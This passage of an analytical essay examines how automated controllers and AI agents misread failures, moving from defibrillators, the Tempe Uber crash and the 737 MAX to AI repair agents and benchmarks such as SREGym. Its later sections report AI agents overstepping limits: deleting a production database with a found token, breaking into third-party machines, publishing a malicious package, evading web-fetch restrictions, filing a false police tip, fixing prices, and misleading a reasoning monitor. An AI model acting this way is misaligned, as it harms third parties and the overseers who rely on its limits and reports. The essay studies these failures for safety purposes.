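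Doctors used to set the devices to react quickly. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they knew this caused more unnecessary shocks, but believed that rapid treatment prevented sudden death. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that belief in MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings, which differed in how long the device waited before treatment:

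| Heart rate, beats per minute | Usual settings | Higher trigger | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Moss and colleagues followed the patients for an average of 1.4 years. Compared with the usual settings, the rate of first wrong treatments was 79% lower with the higher trigger and 76% lower with the longer delay. The death rate was 55% lower with the higher trigger and 44% lower with the longer delay. The 44% figure is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a 70% reduction to a 2% increase. The trial therefore shows clearly that waiting prevents wrong treatment, but the clear evidence of fewer deaths comes from the higher-trigger group, whose devices ignored the slower rhythms.

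The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results "hypothesis generating". It notes that correct treatments also became less common without an increase in bad outcomes, which suggests that many of the slower ventricular rhythms would have ended anyway. It also says the pacing pulses themselves may do harm. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, later looked for the cause of the fall in deaths, which they said had not been fully evaluated.

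Another trial, ADVANCE III, also supports waiting, though it tested a much smaller change. Its longer setting required 30 of 40 intervals between heartbeats to be short, instead of 18 of 24. At 200 beats per minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds. The longer wait reduced wrong shocks without making patients more likely to faint.

Waiting still has a cost. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial by Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic, who advised doctors to wait for certainty even though the devices would then miss some important rhythms. He accepted those misses because patients did better overall. The expected-loss rule gives the same answer if we apply it to timing. Waiting is worthwhile when

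share of alarms that clear during the wait × harm of acting wrongly > share that are real × extra harm from the delay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 100 alarms at 180 beats per minute, 90 clear within a minute and 10 need treatment. An unnecessary treatment does 1 unit of harm, and delaying a necessary one by a minute does 3. Waiting a minute then prevents 90 units of harm and causes 30. At 250 beats per minute, suppose only 20 of 100 alarms clear within a minute, and the delay does 100 units of harm to each of the other 80 patients. Waiting then prevents 20 units and causes 8,000. The longer-delay setting in MADIT-RIT followed this logic by shortening the wait from a minute to 2.5 seconds as the heart rate rose.

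Waiting is useless if no false alarms clear during the wait, because the left side of the formula is then zero. The abandoned gas main in Lawrence would have been just as empty ten minutes later, so a delay in the regulators would only have postponed the fires, unless someone had used the time to find the fault.

### One second in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it dropped her earlier positions from the calculation and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

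Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

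When the one-second wait ended, 0.2 seconds remained before the crash. The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had also decided that the car should not brake hard just to soften a crash it couldn't avoid. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The one-second delay may have made little difference, since the rule against braking to soften a crash would have prevented hard braking anyway. But prompt, hard braking would probably have saved her. The car, a Volvo, had a factory-fitted emergency brake that Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with the brake working. It came on 1.4 seconds before the time of the actual impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had recognised the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for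 her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, also tested the same model on a track with a dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. Other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the cars in automated mode, and needless hard braking could cause more of these collisions. After the Tempe crash, Uber shortened the delay in steps and then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

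The delay was still a poor choice because it used up five-sixths of the remaining time. A patient with a heart rate of 180 can often tolerate a minute's wait, but a car at 43 mph travels 63 feet every second.

### How much time a person needs

Uber also meant the one-second pause to give the operator a chance to take over. A person can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < remaining margin / rate of harm

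The margin is how much further the process can go before it does serious damage, and the rate of harm is how fast the process uses it up. Suppose the pressure in the example of the gas valve with the dead sensor becomes dangerous at 0.9. It starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 per second, so a person has 8 seconds to act. If a cap reduces the valve's speed to a tenth, the person has 80 seconds, which is enough for someone standing beside the valve but not for a technician who has to drive there. In Lawrence, the pressure reached the network's legal maximum four minutes after the first alarm, and the technician shut off the regulators 22 minutes after that.

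In Tempe, the margin was the distance to the pedestrian and the rate was the car's speed. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. Because the operator might have seen the pedestrian sooner, it concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Responding that quickly is feasible, but the operator might have spent part of that time wondering whether the car was about to brake by itself.

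The actual operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The car did not alert her when the one-second pause began, so the software left the emergency to a person who did not know about it.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

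### A correct diagnosis that came too late

The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed were not distracted by anything unrelated to flying. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS, the function that lowered the nose automatically, activated by mistake. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement, trim the aircraft immediately and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

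The real crews also faced the alerts that Boeing's simulator sessions had left out. On both fatal flights and on the Lion Air flight the night before the first crash, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. The pilots also got alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, the altitude disagreement and the stabiliser. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

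The Ethiopian Airlines crew diagnosed the problem correctly, but by then the aircraft had already lost much of the margin they needed to act on it. After the second MCAS command, the pilots discussed the right remedy, the switches that cut power to the trim motor, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before the impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, so the power was probably back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

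NTSB (2019) stressed that it had examined the design assumptions, not the pilots' actions. Its findings therefore show that Boeing's prediction was wrong for these crews, but not how often other crews would have coped. NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that a fault can produce, and to set standards for displays that tell pilots which action is most urgent. The FAA and industry had already warned in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design.

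A handover can fail even if the automation correctly detects that its data are bad. *Your lying virtual eyes* describes Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing everyone on board. Ice crystals had apparently blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had valid data. French investigators found that the stream of failure messages had not helped the crew identify the blocked probes or choose the right procedure. The safety researcher David Woods calls such a sudden handover a "bumpy transfer of control".

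### Why automation makes the handover harder

Decades earlier, the psychologist Bainbridge had described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Strauch sets out her reasoning in a 2017 tribute to the paper, also titled *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate, including failures that nobody foresaw.

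Automation tends to slow each stage of a person's response to a fault. People notice faults later, because their visual monitoring gets worse after about half an hour. They take longer to diagnose them, because they have less recent experience of how the process responds. They may also act less skilfully, because they seldom control the process by hand. As Bainbridge writes, "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one". An experiment by Wickens and Kessel, cited by Strauch, supports the first point. People detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic controller.

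Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly take manual control to keep up their skills, or practise on simulators if that isn't possible. Neither method fully prepares them for an unknown fault, because an instructor can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. For some processes, she also proposed an automatic shutdown when the system detects a failure, if stopping is safe. A person can then diagnose the failure without the process using up the margin.

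In a 1990 paper, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed poor feedback. He argued that a controller that compensates for a fault without reporting it can hide the fault until control is lost. One of his examples was China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, whose autopilot had masked an engine fault. The plane fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

When a controller silently compensates for a fault, the operator gets less warning. Suppose the sensor on the gas valve system works but the pipe has a growing leak, and the valve must open by another 0.05 each hour to hold the pressure at 0.5. The pressure gauge reads 0.5 for ten hours. Then the valve is fully open, the pressure starts to fall, and the operator gets the first alarm when the controller can no longer compensate. If an alarm sounded when the valve reached 0.7, the operator would hear it after four hours and have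 six hours to find the leak before the pressure starts to fall.

That alarm would also sound on a cold evening when customers simply needed more gas. Designers can reduce such false alarms by comparing the valve's position with its usual position in similar weather. Without a comparison like this, operators would have more alerts to sort through.

### When the automation was right

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is strong evidence against assuming that a person should have the final say. As water escaped through the stuck relief valve, emergency pumps started automatically and forced more in, which was the correct response to a leak. But the unlit lamp had convinced the operators that the valve was closed. The water level in one tank, the pressuriser, was also rising, and they took this to mean that the reactor had too much water, so they throttled the pumps.

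The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of time by the standards of a pilot or a driver. According to the account quoted in *Your lying virtual eyes*, they did not diagnose the stuck valve for several hours. A person who takes over therefore needs enough time and must also have better information than the controller, or interpret it better. The operators were relying on a lamp and a level reading that both pointed to the wrong diagnosis. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would probably have suffered far less damage.

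After the accident, some managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove human operators from such systems altogether. Strauch counts Bainbridge's paper among the works that explained why this would make matters worse, because people would still have to design the automation and deal with its failures.

Whether people should be able to override a controller depends partly on how often it is wrong when it acts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an emergency system activates 1,000 times and 990 of those activations are correct. Operators stop 8 of the 10 wrong ones, but they also stop 2% of the correct ones, or about 20. If every mistake does equal harm, their overrides do more harm than good. Now suppose that half the activations are wrong. The same operators stop 400 wrong ones and only 10 correct ones, so their overrides prevent far more harm than they cause. MCAS may well have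 been closer to the second case, because airliners seldom come near a stall, and even a rare sensor fault could then account for a large share of its activations.

The two kinds of mistake also rarely do equal harm. At Crystal River 3, the operators left the emergency pumps running because they couldn't trust their instruments, and the resulting harm was a spill inside the containment building.

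## How AI agents misread failures and act on them

A rule written in advance can't handle a fault that nobody foresaw, and a person may arrive too late, so some engineers want an AI agent to respond first. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly observing and acting, using tools such as a command line. Boris Tane, who has started a company around the idea, proposes that agents answer a system's alarms, fix what they can and call a person only for something new. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) treats such an agent as another form of control automation, and the parts of a control loop do apply to it.

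| Part of the loop | Gas valve | Agent repairing a website |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | A pressure of 0.5 | An instruction to get the site working |
| Sensor | The pressure gauge | Text that its tools return, such as logs and error messages |
| State estimate | The latest reading | The written record of the task so far |
| Diagnosis | Implied by the rule | The explanation that the agent writes |
| Authority | How far the valve can open | Whatever its permissions allow |

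The written record deserves the most attention because it is a language model's only memory of the task. The model rereads the record before each step, so a wrong explanation it writes at step 5 is still among its inputs at step 50, much as Hitomi's false bias stayed in every later estimate.

Unlike a plant controller, an agent can consider explanations that nobody listed. Cruise's software apparently had no category for a person under the car, whereas a language model can at least write down that possibility. Hochstein connects this to Ashby's law, the principle from cybernetics that a controller must be more complex the more states it has to handle. That complexity also makes an agent's behaviour harder for people to predict than a plant controller's.

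Nobody has listed an AI agent's possible actions either. A relay can only disconnect a line or leave it connected, so an analyst using STPA can examine both actions. The gas valve moves in only one way, so a mechanical stop can limit it. But an agent with a command line and an internet connection can write a program, use a password it finds in a file or email a stranger.

Hochstein expects agents to repair many faults successfully. He worries that when a fault is too hard for them, they will keep trying and make it worse, leaving people to sort out the original problem and the attempted repairs at the same time. He imagines engineers fighting agents that won't stop, as the 737 MAX pilots fought MCAS.

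### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for tests.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent found mismatched credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a cloud storage disk). It searched for a token (a password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, which hosted the data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

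When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The volume held the production data. If that explanation is accurate, the case meets all three conditions for harmful misdiagnosis, since the database would have survived if the agent had done nothing. But the agent wrote the explanation afterward, and a language model can give a plausible reason that doesn't describe what happened. Neither company has published the cause of the mismatched credentials, so it is also unclear whether deleting a volume would have fixed them even in staging.

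Crane and Railway disagree about the safeguards. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular tasks, so a token created for managing web addresses could also delete volumes. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that already existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent had much more authority than Crane had meant to give it.

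They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept copies off-site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Crane's earlier pessimism was reasonable. On a Railway forum page titled *Postgress volume lost*, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, and an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

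Later retellings are less reliable. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent used an Amazon key and then tracked down the backups separately, but neither first-hand account includes those details.

Crane and Abdelwahab do agree that Railway carried out the command at once. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, during which customers could undo them, but it did not delay deletions requested by programs. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The deletion had taken nine seconds, so the alert came too late, but a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to undo the command. Railway has since extended the delay to requests from programs.

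A less documented case is a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that it followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured the access controls and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region. Misconfigured access controls would explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion as the repair. Without the agent's record, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the agent misdiagnosed anything.

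### A late delivery reported as a crime

A simulation offers clearer examples because its designers know the true state at every step. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Each model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered stock by email, set prices and had the machine filled.

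In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, then failed to fill the machine because there was nothing to put in. The model concluded that the business was collapsing, looked for a support team that didn't exist and then declared the business closed. The simulation continued and kept charging the $2 fee, which the model mistook for theft and tried to report to the FBI as a cybercrime.

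Nothing the model did could stop the daily fee, so each new charge seemed to confirm the crime. The dead sensor on the gas valve created the same problem, because it kept reading 0 however far the valve opened. The model also escalated as its actions failed, first calling for support, then closing down, and then contacting the police.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same mistake about a delivery and accused the supplier of fraud. It sent emails with shorter and shorter deadlines, down to one second, and threatened increasingly extreme legal action. In both runs, the model could probably have avoided the trouble by waiting a little and checking its stock again. A full memory doesn't seem to explain the failures, because Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a run went wrong and when its record became too long for the model to read at once.

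These were the worst runs. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Later models did much better. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a second version of the test, which covers a simulated year. A higher average doesn't show how often a model misreads an event, but Andon Labs singled out different behaviour this time. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund it didn't send and coordinated prices with competitors.

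Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes something similar in a more recent model, Claude Fable 5. In a business evaluation, the model rationalised taking part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Better information about deliveries would have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it would not prevent price-fixing.

### A target that had been set to switch off

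The same Anthropic assessment, from September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. The models also ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

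In one incident, an internal research model was attacking its assigned machine when the machine disappeared, because the test's designers had set it to run for only 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine and reached the public internet. It ran experiments to find out whether this internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

The model then scanned the addresses around its lost target and mistook the machines there, which belonged to unrelated third parties, for other contestants' targets. It broke in with access tokens and passwords, downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script. It stopped hundreds of actions later, when it recognised the name of a real company.

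Anthropic investigated by restarting the model from chosen points in the record, sometimes after editing what it could read. When restarted near the end, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original ending may have been lucky.

Another rerun suggests why a timed shutdown led to a break-in. Anthropic added an instruction, missing from the original run, that let the model end the task without penalty if it could justify believing that the environment had failed. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it found its target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. A designer creates a similar problem by leaving "none of these" off a controller's list of faults.

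### Taking a restriction for a fault, or working around it

When a tool refuses to open a web address, an agent may mistake the refusal for a bug and reasonably try to fix it by sending the address through a link-shortening service. Or it may understand that someone set the limit deliberately and use the same service to evade it. A log of its actions looks the same in both cases. A clearer error message would help an agent that mistook the limit for a bug, but an agent that knowingly evaded it needs a barrier it can't get around.

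Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, includes cases in which Claude used link shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. In others, it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company gives neither the number of incidents nor their rate. Anthropic's categories also describe what the models did, so a category such as "working around a restriction" doesn't establish how the model interpreted the restriction.

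One case in the October report fits neither description. On 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page about an unsolved homicide included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip about seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). No tool had failed and no rule clearly blocked the form. The model apparently treated a live police form as practice material. The police system flagged the tip as spam.

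The easiest evidence to get for separating a misreading from a deliberate workaround is the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. This reasoning is useful, but it doesn't include everything that influences the model. In July, Anthropic described the security incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, it conceded that the model's own statements were too weak a basis for that conclusion. The explanation that Crane received calls for the same caution.

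Investigators can also question the model, but its answers depend on how they ask. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked an ordinary question, and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read.

Changing the evidence and running the model again is more informative, because it tests what the model does as well as what it says. An agent that has simply misread its situation should change course when the evidence becomes clearer. Anthropic ran this test for three of the four incidents.

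| Model | What it wrote or assumed | What was true | Effect of clearer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was a permitted target | The company only shared a name with the fictional target | Hints that the attack was unauthorised made it go ahead much less often |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica | The internet was real | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real stopped it every time |
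| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was a simulation | The internet was real | Stronger hints changed what it wrote but barely changed what it did |

Opus 4.7's behavior looks most like misreading. It correctly identified the company as real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. It was also careless, because it almost never questioned that assumption.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It had decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. In one set of reruns, adding realistic details to the tool output raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise's boundaries about 45% of the time, with or without those details, which is evidence against simple misreading. But when Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the machine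 was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, which suggests it was not fully indifferent to whether the target was real. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 also judged each piece of the original tool output by itself, and labelled 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for only 1% of its actions. It could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something in the accumulated record kept it from doing so. Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning. The results don't prove that the model knew the truth and hid it, and Anthropic found only weak, inconclusive signs of unstated doubts in its internal activity.

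A model's written reasoning can also mislead a second system that monitors it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it, too, to treat the environment as simulated. Hitomi's fault detection had a similar weakness because it relied on the faulty estimate.

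### When an agent treats its own action as evidence

*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) gives a mathematical reason why an agent might become surer of a diagnosis simply by acting on it. Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion.

Suppose an agent is investigating a faulty database and the evidence so far gives a 0.3 probability that the data are corrupt. An expert who had inspected the data would delete them with probability 0.9 if they were corrupt and 0.05 if they were intact. Anyone who saw that expert delete the data would have good reason to suspect corruption. By Bayes' rule,

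probability of corruption, given that the expert deleted = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

Suppose the agent itself deletes the data without having inspected them. It based that choice on the same 0.3 belief, so the choice adds no information about the data and the probability should stay at 0.3. If the agent updates as it would after watching the expert, the probability rises to 0.89.

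A language model could easily make this mistake because of how developers train it. It first learns to predict text that people wrote, including records of experts at work. In those records, a deletion is evidence of corruption, because the expert had usually checked before deleting. When the model acts as an agent, the software records the model's actions in much the same form. A model that continues the text as it learned to will therefore follow its own deletion with what would come after an expert's.

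If 300 of 1,000 such databases are corrupt, the expert deletes 270 corrupt ones and 35 intact ones, or 305 in all. An agent that imitates the expert's overall behaviour without inspecting anything also deletes about 305, but it selects them without regard to which are corrupt. It therefore deletes about 92 corrupt databases and 213 intact ones, six times as many intact ones as the expert. After each deletion, it assigns an 89% probability that the data were corrupt.

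The error can also compound. Suppose the next decision is whether to delete a backup, and the expert would again choose deletion with probability 0.9 or 0.05. At a belief of 0.3, the imitating agent deletes the backup about 31% of the time. At 0.89, it does so about 80% of the time, and if it counts that deletion as evidence too, its belief rises to 0.99, even though it has received no new information about the data.

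Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, a term from the mathematics of causation for a change that someone makes from outside the system. The rule then becomes

probability of corruption, given that the agent chose to delete = probability of corruption before = 0.3

The results of an agent's action count as evidence about the cause of a failure, though the action itself does not. If an agent deletes data it suspects is corrupted and the errors continue, corruption becomes a less likely explanation. To teach a model this difference, its developers need to correct it with what an expert would have done in the situations the model's own actions create, which recordings of experts at work don't show.

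The argument applies most directly to a model trained only to imitate. Developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to good results. This could teach a model not to treat its own choices as evidence, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Anthropic's reruns come close to testing it. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero around action 1,400, when Mythos 5 published the package. Outside evidence can't easily explain this fall, since most of it pointed to a real internet.

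A second experiment measured how long a warning stays effective. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took after it.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. One would expect this if the model inferred from its own actions that they were permitted. But the experiment measured obedience rather than belief, and the model may instead give an instruction less weight as newer text follows it.

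The evidence from Mythos 5's answers is also mixed. Twice during the task, software replaced the long record with a summary. The share of answers in which the model acknowledged possible harm fell after the first summary, but rose from almost none to about 40% after the second. Only the rise fits the idea that the accumulated text had been suppressing the model's doubts. A cleaner experiment would insert a randomly chosen action and check whether the model became more confident in the diagnosis that the action implied.

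Newer models do better on related tests. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those two models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right in this test, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.

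## What tests of AI repair agents show, and which safeguards carry over

Incidents show how an AI agent can misread a failure, but not the rate at which this happens. To measure how often it does, researchers set up a copy of an online service, break it on purpose and ask an agent to find and repair the fault.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems in which an AI agent must diagnose and repair a faulty online service. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running. Each service runs on Kubernetes, with simulated customers sending requests. The test software introduces one or more faults, such as a wrong network port, a bug in the code or a failing disk. The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands that change the system. It first submits a written diagnosis and later declares its repair finished. A language model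 marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

That last check matters because an alarm can stop even when the defect hasn't been fixed. In 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older set of tests, a script that only kept restarting programs would clear the alarm and leave the defect in place.

### Repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis

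Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each attempted every problem three times.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses | Repairs after a correct diagnosis | Repairs after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 89% | 62% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 84% | 54% |
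| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70% | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 68% | 22% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the success rates are probably out of date. The gap between the last two columns overstates the value of a correct diagnosis, because a hard problem makes both the diagnosis and the repair more likely to fail.

Encouragingly, agents sometimes restored the service after a wrong diagnosis. Some detected that the failure persisted, formed a new explanation and tried again. Others applied a standard fix for the symptom, which worked even though they had not identified the cause. With Stratus and Sonnet 4.6, about 24% of runs ended with a working service despite a wrong diagnosis.

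Repeated attempts rescue some services, but each one is another change to a running service, based on an explanation that may be wrong. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made 3.8 repair attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Retrying is also a form of escalation, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a failed attempt is to do irreversible damage. In an invented example, if that chance is 5% per failed attempt, three failed attempts carry a 14% chance. If it is 0.1%, three carry only 0.3%. SREGym's scores don't show whether retrying is worth the risk, because they measure only whether the service recovers, so an agent that fails harmlessly gets the same score as one that makes the fault worse.

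Clark and colleagues also added brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, as happen in any large service. Every combination of agent and model then made fewer correct diagnoses. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit the disturbance the agent was already investigating, much as Hitomi's software rejected data from its star tracker.

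In one problem, a disk intermittently failed to return data. All the agents attributed the failure to the application's error handling, and in three runs each, neither Stratus nor Claude Code proposed checking the disk. A language model can consider causes that nobody listed for it, but it may still fail to do so. The agents also struggled with overloads that outlast their cause. They reliably found the visible fault in the application, but none identified both parts whose interaction kept the overload going.

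### How the diagnoses went wrong

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs to find the errors behind wrong diagnoses. Ten combinations of agent and model each investigated the same 500 incidents, without attempting repairs. The researchers mapped how each fault had spread from one service to the next, to compare the agent's search with the route it should have found.

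They sorted the errors into three families: the agent never gathered the decisive evidence, misread it, or reasoned without its support. The table gives one error from each family and how often it occurred in the 154 failed runs of an agent called ThinkDepth.ai. A run can contain several errors.

| Family | Example | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence never gathered | No comparison with readings from before the incident | 26% | 52% |
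| Evidence misread | Missing data taken as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Unsupported reasoning | First explanation kept despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% |

Assuming that a silent component is healthy is the opposite of what Amazon's storage servers did in 2011, when they assumed that partners that had stopped responding were dead. Silence fits either explanation, and only another source of evidence can show which is right.

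Failed investigations also tended to be longer. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai took 51 rounds on average when it named the wrong service and 43 when it named the right one. A designer could therefore treat an unusually long search as a weak sign that the diagnosis is wrong.

Lu and colleagues then built a set of checks, DiagGuard, based on their list of errors. It gives the agent a summary of the available data before the first query, and prompts it to review its plan at the start and reconcile its answer with the evidence at the end. DiagGuard raised accuracy in all 14 combinations they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains deserve little weight, because the smallest amounts to two incidents out of 57 and the largest came from an agent that had been right only 3.5% of the time. A firmer result comes from 400 incidents that the researchers ran five times, where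 accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5% and the amount of text the model processed rose by 80%.

DiagGuard worked better against missing evidence than against misreading. The share of runs in which the agent misunderstood a measurement went from 11.8% to 13.6%, not a significant change. A prompt can get a model to open a log it hasn't read, but a model that has misunderstood a reading may well misunderstand it again.

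### Whether a failed repair does harm

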